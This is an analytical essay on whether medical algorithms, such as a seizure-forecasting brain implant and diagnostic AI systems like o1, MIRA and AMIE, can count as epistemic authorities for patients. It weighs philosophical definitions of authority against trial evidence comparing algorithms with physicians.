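# Algorithms as the Only Evidence in Medical Decisions: Epistemic Authority and the Delegation of Control

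## Background: from decision support to an algorithm no one can check

A seizure-warning implant records the brain's electrical activity and estimates how likely its wearer is to have an epileptic seizure soon. According to *An Implantable Device that Converses with Patients and Learns to Co-Manage Epilepsy* (Goldblum, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 70 million people have epilepsy, and medication fails to control the seizures of about a third of them. Many patients spend less than 1% of their lives having seizures, but they spend the rest not knowing when the next one will come (DiLorenzo, Leyde and Kaplan, 2019, *Neural State Monitoring in the Treatment of Epilepsy*). With some warning, a person could get out of the swimming pool, stay off the road or take a fast-acting drug.

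The implant is also the clearest case of a wider problem in medicine. Some algorithms answer a clinical question better than any doctor the patient can reach, and sometimes the algorithm's output is the patient's only evidence. A woman whose implant signals a high risk may feel well, and her neurologist would have nothing to add even if she reached him.

### The Melbourne trial

*Prediction of seizure likelihood with a long-term, implanted seizure advisory system* (Cook, O'Brien, Berkovic and colleagues, 2013) describes the first trial in people, which enrolled patients at three centres in Melbourne, Australia, between March 2010 and June 2011. All were adults with drug-resistant focal epilepsy, in which seizures start in one part of the brain, and had between two and twelve disabling seizures a month. Fifteen of them received the implant, made by the Seattle company NeuroVista, which also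 paid for the trial.

Cook, Varsavsky and colleagues (2014) describe the system in *The Dynamics of the Epileptic Brain Reveal Long-Memory Processes*. Sixteen electrodes lie on the surface of the brain, over the area where doctors believe the seizures begin. Wires run down the neck to a transmitter below the collarbone, which samples each channel 400 times a second and sends the signal to a handheld unit. Software on the unit splits the signal into frequency bands and measures how much energy each band holds, or how jagged its trace is, over five-second windows. There are several hundred possible combinations of electrode, filter and measure, and a training process picks the 16 that work best for each patient. A classifier then compares the current set of 16 numbers with sets from earlier recordings, roughly by looking for the closest matches. The result switches on one of three lights: red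 for a high likelihood of seizure, white for intermediate, and blue for low.

At first the unit showed patients no lights and only recorded, so that engineers could build an algorithm for each patient from that patient's own seizures. Patients entered the advisory phase, in which they received warnings, only if their algorithm's sensitivity (the share of seizures that came during a red warning) was above 65% and better than chance. Eleven patients' algorithms passed, with estimated sensitivities from 65% to 100%. Three failed, and one patient had the device removed before it had gathered enough data.

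Performance was somewhat less consistent in daily use. NeuroNews International's *Implanted device predicts epilepsy seizures in humans* reports sensitivity between 56% and 100% in eight patients over four months, so the lowest result was below the threshold for entry. Warnings came an average of 114 minutes before a seizure, according to DiLorenzo and colleagues, who helped develop the system, but ranged from five minutes to sixteen hours. The blue light worked better, but only five patients had it. Four of them never had a seizure while it was on. Many patients' algorithms also needed retraining about every four months.

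It is less clear whether any of this helped the patients. Cook, O'Brien and colleagues counted 11 device-related adverse events in the first four months, two of them serious, and two more serious events within the year. Four months into the advisory phase, they found no significant change in anxiety, depression, seizure severity or quality of life. A trial this small could easily miss a real benefit, but it gives no reason to assume there was one. Medical Xpress' *Implanted device predicts epilepsy seizures in humans* (2013) carried a comment by the epilepsy specialists Christian Elger and Florian Mormann, who called the trial a milestone and thought the device's usefulness would depend on how many false alarms and missed seizures patients could tolerate.

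Goldblum and colleagues note that no approved implant for treating epilepsy in the United States yet informs its wearer in real time. The EpiSight recorder, which the FDA (2026) cleared in June, and the earlier Minder implant collect brain recordings for a clinician to interpret. Minder's maker plans to add AI forecasts for patients, according to Dallas Innovates' *With U.S. HQ in Dallas, Epiminder Gets FDA Authorization for Implantable Monitor*. Europe has certified the Episeras earpiece, a warning device that needs no surgery, as pharmaphorum's *Wearable alert system for epileptics set for European launch* reported. The earpiece is now in a randomised trial, and in November Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Intelligentes Mini-EEG kann vor epileptischen Anfällen warnen* (2026) described interim results in which it detected a large share of seizures in advance.

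### Why nobody else can see it coming

Some patients sense a seizure coming because they have an aura, a strange feeling or sensation that precedes it. Sometimes a relative notices a change in the patient, and some dogs seem to give a few minutes' notice. Patients with none of these warnings notice nothing unusual in the hour before a seizure.

A neurologist is not much better placed than the patient to check the algorithm. Neurologists can mark where a seizure began on a recording, and the developers relied on them for this, but the changes that come earlier are much harder to find. DiLorenzo and colleagues report that the engineers built and tested more than 5,000 candidate measures to find ones that differed between the period before a seizure and ordinary periods. They also report that no group had definitively shown an algorithm predicting seizures better than chance before this project.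 Even a neurologist who could recognize the pattern by eye would have to be watching the trace as the patient went about daily life.

Patients also cannot easily check the lights against their own experience, because many do not know how often they have seizures. The developers compared the seizure rates that patients reported on enrolment with the rates that the electrodes later recorded. One patient had reported about 6% of the recorded rate, and another had reported more than thirteen times the recorded rate. One patient in the trial had complained only of drowsiness and a foggy head in the mornings, but turned out to be having large numbers of seizures at night.

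### What the accuracy figures measure

When people call a medical algorithm accurate, they may have any of several measures in mind. One is sensitivity, the share of real cases that the algorithm flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. The base rate is how common the condition is, among the people or periods of time in question, before anyone looks at the algorithm's output. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct.

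A patient looking at a red light needs to know the positive predictive value, but the headline figure is usually the sensitivity, and the two can differ widely. Most hours in the life of a person with epilepsy are not followed by a seizure, so even a low error rate across those hours can produce more false alarms than there are seizures. For the same reason, a red light from an algorithm of fixed sensitivity and specificity is less likely to be correct for someone with two seizures a month than for someone with twelve.

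Over 19 days in the Melbourne data, one patient had three seizures, all under a red light, which is 100% sensitivity. But there were eight red warnings in those 19 days, so at least five passed without a seizure. The perfect scores also rest on very few events, since the two patients with 100% sensitivity in the advisory phase had three predicted seizures each.

A warning light that stayed red all day would catch every seizure but be useless, so the trial required the algorithms to beat chance as well as reach 65% sensitivity. According to DiLorenzo and colleagues, the developers calculated how many seizures random warnings would catch if they were on for the same proportion of the time, and credited the algorithm only with the seizures it caught beyond that number.

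Specificity is hard to define for a device that measures continuously, because it is not obvious what counts as one occasion without a seizure. A 2026 review, *EEG-Based Seizure Prediction Approaches Within Clinically Relevant Pre-seizure Windows Using Scalp EEG*, recommends that researchers report false alarms per hour and total time in warning. It also separates three easily confused tasks: detecting a seizure that has already begun, predicting one that is imminent, and forecasting a longer period of raised risk. The Melbourne lights, which marked periods of high, moderate and low seizure likelihood, come closest to forecasting. Another 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, describes forecasting as distinct from detection and harder, so a wristband's good score at detecting convulsions is no evidence that any device can forecast them.

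### Ordinary decision support

Most medical software works in much easier conditions. Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or a recommendation about a patient, such as a drug-interaction alert, and leaves the decision to the clinician. Legal definitions are narrower and differ between countries.

Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, has a urinary infection, and his doctor starts to prescribe the antibiotic co-trimoxazole. The prescribing software checks the order against his medication list using a database of drug interactions, and displays a warning that the antibiotic slows the breakdown of warfarin and that the combination can cause serious bleeding. The doctor can look the interaction up or ring a pharmacist. She also knows things about him that aren't in the database, perhaps that he reacted badly to the usual alternative,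 or that he has taken this combination before without trouble, with extra blood tests. She may choose another antibiotic, or she may go ahead, adjust the warfarin and test his clotting in a few days. If the alert is wrong or irrelevant, dismissing it takes her a few seconds.

The implants now on the American market stay close to this pattern. With Minder, for example, a physician reads the recording and draws the conclusion. The FDA's summary for the device, reproduced in Innolitics' *Minder System*, requires labelling to state that it is not a standalone diagnostic and does not replace clinical decision making.

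Very little of the pattern is left with the Melbourne implant. The warning goes to the patient, with no clinician present. It comes without a reason, and a printout of the 16 numbers behind it would give her nothing to compare with what she knows about herself. She can wait to see whether the seizure comes, but by then it is too late to decide. If she takes a drug and no seizure follows, she cannot tell whether the drug prevented one or the warning was a false alarm.

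### Three separate questions

The decision is still hers, because the red light does not inject anything or stop the car. An algorithm like this one raises three questions, and answering one does not settle the others. Is it an epistemic authority, meaning a source better placed than the patient or her doctor to get this kind of question right? Is it the only usable evidence they have? And may they give it decision control, the power to settle what happens, including by vetoing or stopping an action?

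The Melbourne trial fairly supports answering yes to the first two questions for patients whose algorithms passed and who had no auras. It did not test the third, because the device only gave advice, and patients differed widely in how much they trusted that advice. The questions can also have different answers in practice.

An algorithm can be an authority without being the only evidence or making the decision. For example, a patient may have an implant that forecasts seizures well and also a reliable aura a minute or two before each one. The implant is the better source on whether the afternoon is safe because it gives much longer notice. She still has evidence of her own, and she decides what to do.

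The three patients whose algorithms failed show how an algorithm could be the only evidence without being an authority. If the investigators had switched on the lights anyway, a patient with no aura would have had nothing else to consult. She would still have had no good reason to believe the lights, because being her only source would not have made the algorithm more accurate.

A device can have control without having either of the other two properties. Some epilepsy implants already in use are closed-loop devices, which measure the body and adjust treatment without approval each time. Goldblum and colleagues describe how these implants stimulate their target when the signal meets criteria that a physician has programmed, often over months of visits. Such a device does not have to read the signal better than a neurologist would, and the physician who sets the criteria can also draw on the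 patient's history and other tests. The device has control because a response is useful only if it comes at once, and the device is there at any hour to provide it.

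## What an epistemic authority is, and whether an algorithm can be one

Whether the Melbourne implant is an epistemic authority depends partly on what the term means. It comes from social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people rely on others for what they know. Most philosophers accept that an authority is always an authority for somebody on some range of questions, as a virologist may be for a plumber on questions about viruses. Philosophers disagree about whether the source must actually be better placed to answer those questions than the person who relies on it, or whether it is enough that she thinks so.

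### Better placed, or only thought to be

On a purely objective definition, a source is an authority for a person if it is substantially better placed than she is to find out what she wants to know, whatever she thinks of it. On a purely subjective definition, it is an authority if she believes it is substantially better placed, even if she is wrong. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, prefers a definition that combines the two, on which she must correctly believe that the source is substantially better placed. He also offers a stricter, functional definition, on which she must correctly believe that the source is able and prepared to help her reach her goal, and that ability must come from its better position.

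The word "substantially" excludes near-equals. If one person is right 80% of the time and another 78%, Jäger would not normally call the first an authority for the second. He also defines authority at a particular time, because a source can lose it. A doctor whose advice has always been sound stops being an authority when she tells her patient to take 4,000 pills a day. A Melbourne implant could lose its authority much less noticeably. Without retraining, it might be an authority for its wearer in March but not in August, and the wearer would see the same lights going on and off.

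On a rival account, which deals specifically with predictive brain implants, a device is an authority for its user on some range of questions if and only if she thinks that relying on it puts her in a better epistemic position than she would otherwise be in. Philosophers call this definition internalist because it depends on the user's own beliefs, not on whether the device is really better placed. The account's proponents consider and reject an externalist version, on which the device is an authority if and only if relying on it does put her in a better position.

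Suppose a woman trusts tea leaves over her competent doctors. On the internalist definition, the tea leaves are her authority on her health and the doctors are not, and its proponents accept this result. The externalist definition gives the opposite answer. On Jäger's definition, neither is her authority, because her belief in the tea leaves is mistaken and she has no such belief in the doctors.

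Suppose a man's implant forecasts his seizures very well, but he ignores it. The implant is not an authority for him on the internalist definition, but it is on the externalist one, because he would be better off if he relied on it. Jäger would not call it a recognised authority, but he uses the term "de facto authority" for a source that really is better placed, whatever the person believes. With that term, we can say that the man is failing to recognise an authority available to him, whereas the internalist cannot describe this as a mistake about authority.

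The internalists reject the externalist version because it needs an outside standard for when a person's position has improved, and because people remain free to trust somebody else anyway. The need for a standard is not much of a problem with seizures, which either happen or don't and which the electrodes record. The freedom to trust somebody else only shows that people can overlook an authority. The internalists also appeal to accuracy when they argue that well-calibrated devices qualify as authorities, although their own definition doesn't require accuracy.

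Their definition is more useful for explaining what patients do. In earlier interviews, some users of predictive implants said that they distrusted and ignored the device after early predictions had been wrong or had missed their target. They then stopped giving the system feedback, and it made more mistakes as a result. A patient's low opinion of a device can therefore help to make it less accurate.

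Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, suggests that epistemologists made up the category of epistemic authority for theoretical purposes, and that there need not be a single correct definition. If so, the choice of definition depends on its purpose. A patient deciding whether to drive needs to know whether the implant is better placed than she is, so a definition that leaves this out is of no use to her. Whether she recognises that the implant is better placed is a separate matter, but it is important because she won't benefit from a source she ignores.

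### Experts, thermometers and fire chiefs

An authority need not be an expert. Jäger quotes the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who defines an expert as someone with more true beliefs and fewer false ones about a subject than most people, and a very substantial number of true beliefs in absolute terms. Elsewhere Goldman adds that an expert can use this knowledge to answer new questions. Expertise therefore has a fixed threshold, whereas authority is relative to another person. A grandmother who knows very little zoology can be an authority for her grandson on how fish breathe. Conversely, the world's leading epilepsy specialist is not an authority, in Jäger's functional sense, for a patient she has no time to see.

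The implant is not an expert by Goldman's standard. Even if its outputs counted as beliefs, they would cover only one question about one person's brain. It can't determine why she has seizures or whether a different drug would suit her.

It is harder to say how the implant differs from an instrument. A parent who uses a thermometer is in a much better position to judge whether a child has a fever than one who relies on a hand on the forehead. Jäger accepts that people speak of instruments as having authority, but he thinks the authority of persons is more fundamental, because instruments are products of what people know. Bell reports a broader definition from the philosopher Rico Hauswald, on which an authority is anything that indicates the truth of a proposition strongly enough that a person should adopt the attitude it suggests. Bell objects that tree rings would then be authorities on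 the age of trees, and that authority would be nothing more than reliability.

One difference is that the implant does more of the reasoning. A thermometer gives a number, and the parent decides whether the child is ill. The implant draws a conclusion from its measurements, and the patient sees only the conclusion. Alvarado (2023), in *AI as an Epistemic Technology*, similarly distinguishes AI from many other technologies designed for use in inquiry. AI is designed to work on the content of inquiry, such as data, through operations like prediction and analysis.

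Instruments and epistemic authorities differ in degree. A thermometer with a light that comes on above 38 degrees also gives its user a conclusion, although anyone can repeat the comparison. There is probably no exact point at which an instrument becomes an authority, but a patient can do without one as long as she knows how much of the reasoning she is taking on trust.

Institutional standing is also different from epistemic authority. Jäger's example is the head of a fire department, who has the power to give orders. Philosophers call this practical authority, as opposed to theoretical authority, which concerns what to believe. The department gave the chief that power because of superior knowledge about fires, but a person can have either one without the other. A badly chosen chief can still give orders, and a retired chief may know more than anyone at the scene but have no right to command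 them. A regulator's approval lets a company sell a device but does not make the device more accurate. The Melbourne implant was experimental and had no official standing, but for some patients it was the best available source on when a seizure was likely.

### The dog that is never wrong

Suppose a dog has predicted every one of its owner's seizures and has never given a false alarm. The owner knows that the dog has no training in neurology and can't explain what it notices, but she acts on its warnings and is better off for it.

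The internalists use this example to show that an authority need not be an expert. The dog clearly qualifies under their definition, and it also qualifies under the externalist one. Whether it qualifies under Jäger's functional version is less clear, because a dog that merely becomes restless may not be "prepared to help" anyone, though a trained alert dog might be. Some philosophers hold that an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons for its judgments. They would have to exclude the dog because it gives no reasons.

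The dog makes it harder to argue that all non-human authority comes from people. One can trace a thermometer's authority to the people who understood heat and built it, but nobody designed the dog's ability. If the dog is an authority, its record must be enough to make it one.

Someone could object that the dog is only a sign, like the tree rings. The owner would then have all the knowledge, since she has noticed that the dog gets restless before her seizures and draws the conclusion herself. But the same would apply to a red light on a handheld unit. Anyone who wants to exclude the dog and include the implant has to find a relevant difference between them, and the amount of computation inside the implant doesn't seem to be one. The owner has the same reason to move away from the stove when the dog warns her, whichever description she accepts.

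It seems better to count the dog as an authority and accept that being one doesn't imply understanding, an ability to answer follow-up questions, or a right to be obeyed. The implant is closer to the dog than to a doctor in these respects. Its main advantage over the dog is that its developers measured its errors against recordings. The owner judges her dog by her own count of her seizures, which may be far too low, as it was for one Melbourne patient. The dog could miss many seizures and still seem perfect to her if she missed them too.

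### The argument that some algorithms qualify

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, adopts Jäger's functional definition and argues that some AI systems probably meet it. With the steps written out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A source is an authority for a person on some question if it is substantially better placed than she is to answer it, she correctly believes this, and it can help her to the answer.
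2. Being better placed is a matter of answering reliably, and does not require beliefs or an intention to communicate.
3. Some algorithms answer certain medical questions much more reliably than the people who use them.
4. Some of those people correctly believe this and can use the output.
5. So some algorithms are authorities for some people on some questions.

The claim about reliability is easier to support than it looks, because the algorithm only has to be more reliable than the user. A patient with no aura has little to go on except how often she usually has seizures, and an algorithm does not have to be very good to improve on that. Even for the Melbourne patient, whose red lights were mostly not followed by seizures, the implant could have been an authority on when the risk was raised, though it would have been a mistake to take each red light to mean that a seizure was coming. The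 claim that an algorithm does better than doctors is much stronger and needs evidence from trials.

Jäger also requires the source to be "able, and prepared" to help, which needs some interpretation because an algorithm is not willing or unwilling to do anything. But engineers can set it up to answer at the right time and in a form the patient can use, and this seems to be all the help she needs from it. Tree rings lack this, so the functional definition partly meets Bell's objection.

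Lange gives some further, weaker reasons. AI systems already fill advisory roles, the gap between system and user resembles the one between expert and layperson, and human experts are often hard to follow too. An unreliable system could share all these resemblances. The growing use of algorithms in medicine doesn't prove much either, since hospitals can adopt bad software.

Most of the disagreement is about whether reliability is enough to make an algorithm an epistemic authority. Bell notes that philosophers conventionally define an epistemic authority as someone who can give others information through testimony because of superior knowledge or ability. Most accounts of testimony require an intention to communicate, and Bell presumes that current AI systems lack such mental states. On the conventional definition, then, they can't be authorities, however accurate they are. Ferrario, Facchini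 and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that AI systems can't be experts because they lack the understanding that expertise requires, and that they can be authorities only in a weak sense.

Lange replies that since it seems so plausible that AI systems already serve as authorities, we should reject the definitions that require beliefs. This won't persuade anyone who doesn't share the intuition. Bell's reply is more useful. It leaves the definitions alone and reasons about an AI system as if it were a human testifier, wherever the comparison holds. The comparison holds when the system shares the features that matter in the human case and no known difference undermines it. For example, a good track record is a reason to rely on a human adviser because it is evidence that the adviser is likely to be right, and it is the same kind of evidence for an algorithm. The comparison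 fails for sincerity and for having something to lose from bad advice, since neither has a counterpart in an algorithm.

This seems right for the implant. Its lack of beliefs does not affect how often seizures follow its red lights, so it is no objection to relying on the lights to predict seizures. The lack of beliefs does matter if the patient wants more than prediction, such as extra care when a mistake would be dangerous. A doctor who knows that a wrong answer could kill someone may double-check it first, but the implant applies the same procedure whether its wearer is in bed or on a ladder.

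Others argue that AI systems are just tools. Alvarado's classification of AI as an epistemic technology does not clearly support this view, because it places AI closer to the work of finding things out than a stethoscope is and leaves open whether any particular system deserves trust. According to Alvarado, any trust people place in such a system should concern only its capacity to provide knowledge, unlike their trust in a friend. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, go further and argue that with AI the categories of scientific instrument and expert need not exclude each other. They also point out that people who compare AI to experts are claiming only that it could be a source of authority, not that it is an expert.

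### What a physician's authority rests on

A more specifically medical objection depends on an account of why doctors have authority. *Doctor Knows Best* (Popowicz, 2021) begins with a visit to a dermatologist about a spreading rash. Popowicz suspected a new mattress and had some evidence, since the rash had appeared soon after the purchase and on the parts of the arms that touched it. The dermatologist replied, "Forget about the mattress," and Popowicz dropped the idea.

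It isn't obvious why this was reasonable. Evidence-based medicine, the movement to base treatment on the best available research, ranks kinds of evidence by quality. Systematic reviews are at the top, followed by randomised trials and then observational studies, with expert judgment and reasoning about mechanisms at the bottom. A patient might therefore wonder why she should listen to her doctor's opinion.

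Popowicz answers that a doctor's authority comes from knowing how to take part in a good method of inquiry. The doctor has the necessary skills and access to the evidence, while the patient mostly lacks the skills. The patient values the answers the method can provide and recognises that the doctor knows how to use it. The doctor can therefore direct how she conducts her own inquiry, including which facts count as evidence and how much weight they deserve. The dermatologist was ruling that the mattress was not a good reason for a diagnosis, rather than adding another opinion about the rash.

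This authority has limits. If a patient says she would not want to live with a certain side effect, the doctor has to accept that, because medicine has no method for working out what makes her life worth living. The doctor can correct her if she says the side effect is bound to happen and the research shows that it is rare. She also has information the doctor needs, such as what her symptoms feel like, so they have to work on the question together.

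### Causes and correlations

Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, use this account to argue that medical AI is not an authority. If medicine's authority comes from its scientific method, an algorithm would have to share that method to be an authority. Medical researchers form and test hypotheses to find causes, whereas machine learning searches large amounts of data for correlations and needs no prior theory of the illness. They conclude that AI should remain one of the doctor's tools as long as medicine aims to establish why something happens as well as whether it does.

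The philosopher A. J. London gives the standard reply. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still do not know exactly why lithium steadies mood. If medicine accepts these drugs because they work, it seems inconsistent to reject an accurate algorithm because nobody can explain it. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) adds that experienced clinicians recognise patterns before they think about mechanisms. Kerasidou and Kerasidou answer that medicine tries to close the gaps in its causal knowledge, for example with randomised trials, rather than simply accepting them. In their view, accepting something merely because it works may be sensible in practice, but it does not justify a claim to knowledge.

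Both sides fail to distinguish knowing that a treatment works from knowing how it works. A randomised trial can show that a drug makes patients better without showing how. Doctors therefore have causal knowledge about lithium even though its mechanism is unclear, so it is a poor comparison for a bare correlation. But the same distinction weakens the objection. Medical rankings of evidence place randomised trials close to the top and reasoning about mechanisms at the bottom, so doctors often settle for knowing that a treatment works.

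Which question the patient is asking matters more. If she wants to know whether a seizure is likely this afternoon, a stable correlation is enough, just as a falling barometer is a good reason to expect rain even though it doesn't cause rain. If she wants to know whether taking a drug now would prevent the seizure, she needs causal knowledge, which the red light does not provide. The objection therefore succeeds against treating a forecasting algorithm as an authority on treatment, but not against treating it as an authority on the forecast.

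Causal knowledge would still help with the forecast, because correlations can stop holding when conditions change. Someone who understood why certain brain activity comes before a seizure might be able to predict whether a new medicine would disturb the pattern. Without that understanding, people have to keep checking the algorithm against new seizures. This is a good reason to limit how long and in what circumstances an algorithm counts as an authority.

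### What is left to the physician

When an algorithm is more accurate than a doctor on some question, the doctor is no longer the best source for the answer. A neurologist looking at the Melbourne recordings could not tell the patient to ignore a red light, as the dermatologist did, because he can't reliably see the warning signs himself.

The doctor may still be able to tell the patient to ignore the lights for other reasons, such as a failed electrode or a new drug she has started since the last retraining. He can also explain how her seizure rate affects the chance that a red light is correct. Popowicz locates the doctor's authority in judgments like these about how much weight the evidence deserves, and he can make them without forecasting seizures better than the implant.

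But this kind of authority depends on knowing how the developers tested the algorithm and what could make it unreliable. Many neurologists may know less about this than the engineers do. Kerasidou and Kerasidou call for changes in medical training for a similar reason. A neurologist who has not learned these things is still an authority on epilepsy, but much less of one on whether to trust the implant.

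Many patients will also depend on the neurologist to identify the implant as an authority. Jäger points out that when authority requires recognition, it does not automatically pass along a chain. The implant may be an authority for the neurologist, and the neurologist for the patient, without the implant being an authority for the patient, because she has no opinion about it. If the neurologist explains the implant's record to her and she comes to believe, correctly, that it is better placed than she is, it becomes an authority for her too.

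Popowicz concedes that patients might have little need to defer to doctors if AI systems could do everything doctors do, including giving this sort of guidance, but thought in 2021 that this was still far off. A seizure forecaster gives no such guidance, although a different system might give some. The neurologist would still have the power to prescribe her drugs, but that power comes from his institutional standing, and he would have it even if he were wrong about the implant.

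## More competent than any available expert: what the claim means and what trials show

An algorithm can be an epistemic authority for a patient if it is much better placed than she is to judge medical questions. To be more competent than any available expert, it has to outperform every doctor she could consult in time. Whether it does depends on the task, the patients, the doctors it is compared with, how soon and at what cost she could see them, and how the correct answer is determined. Headlines about AI outperforming doctors usually give only the task and a percentage.

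### Which doctors, and when

A trial's result can depend on whom the AI is compared with. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a test on 56 difficult cases in which Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians did. The physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The system therefore outperformed doctors relying on their own knowledge, but a patient with a puzzling illness can usually find a doctor who consults references and colleagues.

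Whether an algorithm is more competent than any available expert depends on which experts the patient can reach, as well as on the algorithm's accuracy. A mediocre algorithm may meet this standard in a rural hospital at three in the morning, even if a very good one fails to meet it in a city where the family doctor can call a specialist. A doctor who reads scans better than the software is not available in practice if the patient can't afford the fee or can't get an appointment in time.

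Medical Economics also describes a 2023 randomised trial in which patients with type 2 diabetes used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin. They reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 days for patients under standard care by physicians. Availability probably explains much of the difference. The physicians presumably knew how to adjust insulin, but patients may wait weeks for an appointment, whereas they can consult software at home every day.

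### Who decides what the right answer was

In many studies, doctors judge whether the algorithm's answer is correct. In one experiment in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), two physicians graded lists of possible diagnoses and gave the same grade only 54% of the time. Other researchers compare the algorithm's answer with a clinical guideline or with the diagnosis that a hospital recorded at discharge.

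An algorithm can beat individual doctors when a panel's judgment is the standard, because a panel with plenty of time and the full record is usually more reliable than one doctor at work. But researchers can't use this standard to show that the algorithm is better than the panel, because they count any disagreement with the panel as an error, even when the algorithm has detected something the panel missed.

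Forecasts are different because they can be checked against later events. In 2025 the FDA authorised Clairity Breast, software that estimates a woman's five-year risk of developing breast cancer from an ordinary screening mammogram. A radiologist can look for a tumour in the same image and judge the density of the tissue, a known risk factor, but she can't read a five-year risk from fine patterns in a clear mammogram. Researchers check the software's estimates by waiting to see which women develop cancer, so the check doesn't depend on a doctor's opinion.

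An algorithm can easily be better than any available expert at forecasts like this, because no expert makes them by eye. A more demanding test compares the algorithm with other ways of making the forecast, such as a questionnaire about age and family history. The developers of the Melbourne seizure implant compared their algorithms with random warnings for a similar reason.

Researchers also learn little from a single outcome about whether a risk estimate was right. If the software gives a woman a 4% risk of cancer, she may stay healthy or fall ill, and neither outcome would show that the estimate was wrong. Researchers can only check whether about 40 in every 1,000 women with that estimate develop cancer, a property called calibration. This becomes harder once women act on the estimates, because a preventive drug that works will make the original estimates look too high.

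### Better on average, worse for some

Suppose an algorithm is right for 94.4% of patients in a group that makes up 90% of the population, and for 70% of everyone else. Its average accuracy is about 92%, higher than that of a doctor who is right 85% of the time with both groups. Among 1,000 patients, the doctor would make 150 mistakes and the algorithm about 80. But among the 100 patients in the smaller group, the doctor would make 15 mistakes and the algorithm 30.

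The average is a very poor guide to how the minority fares. With these numbers, the algorithm could be wrong about 99 of the 100 minority patients and still match the doctor overall.

A small study would be unlikely to reveal the problem. In a sample of 76 patients, about eight would belong to the minority. On average, the doctor would get six or seven of them right and the algorithm five or six, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

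If a doctor can tell which group a patient is in, the best policy is to use the algorithm for the majority and the doctor for the minority, which raises average accuracy to about 93.5%. If nobody can tell, 92% is the best estimate for any one patient, and her odds are better with the algorithm even though she may be in the minority. Patients have the most reason to worry if they are visibly unusual in a way that the developers never tested, perhaps because of childhood brain surgery or a rare form of epilepsy. They know that the average may not apply to them, but they have no other figure to go by.

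### Diagnosis in the emergency department

In one of the more realistic comparisons of 2026, Brodeur and colleagues used 76 real cases from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. At three points in each case, OpenAI's o1 model and two senior internal medicine physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses from the text available so far. Two other senior physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them, and for the great majority they said they couldn't tell whether the writer was a human or an AI. The table gives the share of cases in which a list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

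| Stage | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

o1's lead over the better physician shrank from nine patients at triage to two by admission. The model's advantage was greatest when the least information was available, which is also when a wrong first guess can lead to the wrong care.

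Two internists can't represent all available experts, and emergency physicians would ordinarily have seen these patients. Brodeur and colleagues also point out that emergency decisions are often less about the exact diagnosis than about whom to treat first, whom to admit and what to do at once. In their separate experiment with teaching cases, an earlier version of the model listed a median of 92% of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, which was not significantly more than the physicians listed.

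*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) tested MIRA, an AI agent, meaning a language model that can take actions with software tools. Working inside a simulated health record, MIRA questioned a simulated patient, whose answers a second language model drew from a real patient's notes. It then ordered tests, received the real results, made a diagnosis and planned treatment. In 311 cases, MIRA's diagnosis matched the one recorded at discharge 87.8% of the time. The rate was 78.1% for four board-certified physicians working under the same conditions, and 71.1% for a group made up mostly of doctors still in training.

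These cases also came from Beth Israel Deaconess, so both results rest on the patients of one hospital. The cases covered only eight conditions. The researchers wanted cases that a doctor could solve with the first day's data, so they selected patients whose emergency-department diagnosis corresponded to the final one. MIRA beat physicians who were typing questions into a simulated record, but the comparison can't show whether it would have caught diagnoses that the treating doctors initially missed, because the selection excluded such cases.

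MIRA's accuracy varied a good deal by disease. In the full set of 574 cases, it correctly diagnosed 98.6% of patients with appendicitis but only 72.4% of those with pneumonia. The physicians also did relatively badly on pneumonia, and a recorded diagnosis of pneumonia may be less certain than one of appendicitis made after a surgeon has removed an inflamed appendix. A patient couldn't use these figures to decide whether to trust MIRA, because she would already have to know her diagnosis. She would need figures for groups she can identify on arrival, such as people of her age and sex with her symptoms.

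Ferber and colleagues partly did this by altering the simulated patients. When they changed the patient's sex, MIRA's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points over 80 cases (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 17.5). The fall was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for testing six alterations, so they concluded that MIRA's performance was stable. But the experiment was too small to support this conclusion, since its results are compatible with a fall larger than MIRA's lead over the board-certified physicians.

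### Planning treatment

Treatment plans are harder to score than diagnoses, because two good doctors may reasonably choose differently for the same patient. Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, tested Google's medical system AMIE with actors who played patients in 100 invented scenarios, each with three text-chat visits. The actors went through each scenario once with AMIE and once with one of 21 primary care physicians. Specialists graded the plans without knowing the source. *Nature* published the study the following year as Saab, Stutz and colleagues (2026), *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*.

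In the 2025 version, the specialists judged 88% of AMIE's plans appropriate after the first visit, against 74% of the physicians' plans. There was no significant difference after the later visits. AMIE's largest lead was in the precision of its treatment recommendations, which the specialists found precise enough in 94% of first visits, against 67% for the physicians. Topol's *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine* gives an example in which the physician recommended an antibiotic, while AMIE named the drug, dose and duration and added a reminder to check for a penicillin allergy. The extra detail is useful, but the physician may have left it for the prescription.

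AMIE also followed guidelines more closely than the physicians did, and the design of the test helped it. The researchers built every scenario around a pair of published guidelines and gave both AMIE and the physicians a library of 627 to consult. AMIE could take in several long documents at once during a consultation. Topol objects that following guidelines closely isn't always good care, because guidelines are meant for most patients and often rest on expert opinion. A patient with unusual needs or several illnesses may do better with a doctor who departs from them.

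The study compared AMIE with primary care physicians and used specialists as judges. AMIE did at least as well as the physicians on problems in cardiology, neurology and three other specialties. This comparison is fair for the many patients whose available expert is a primary care physician, but it gives no reason to prefer AMIE to a cardiologist for patients who can see one.

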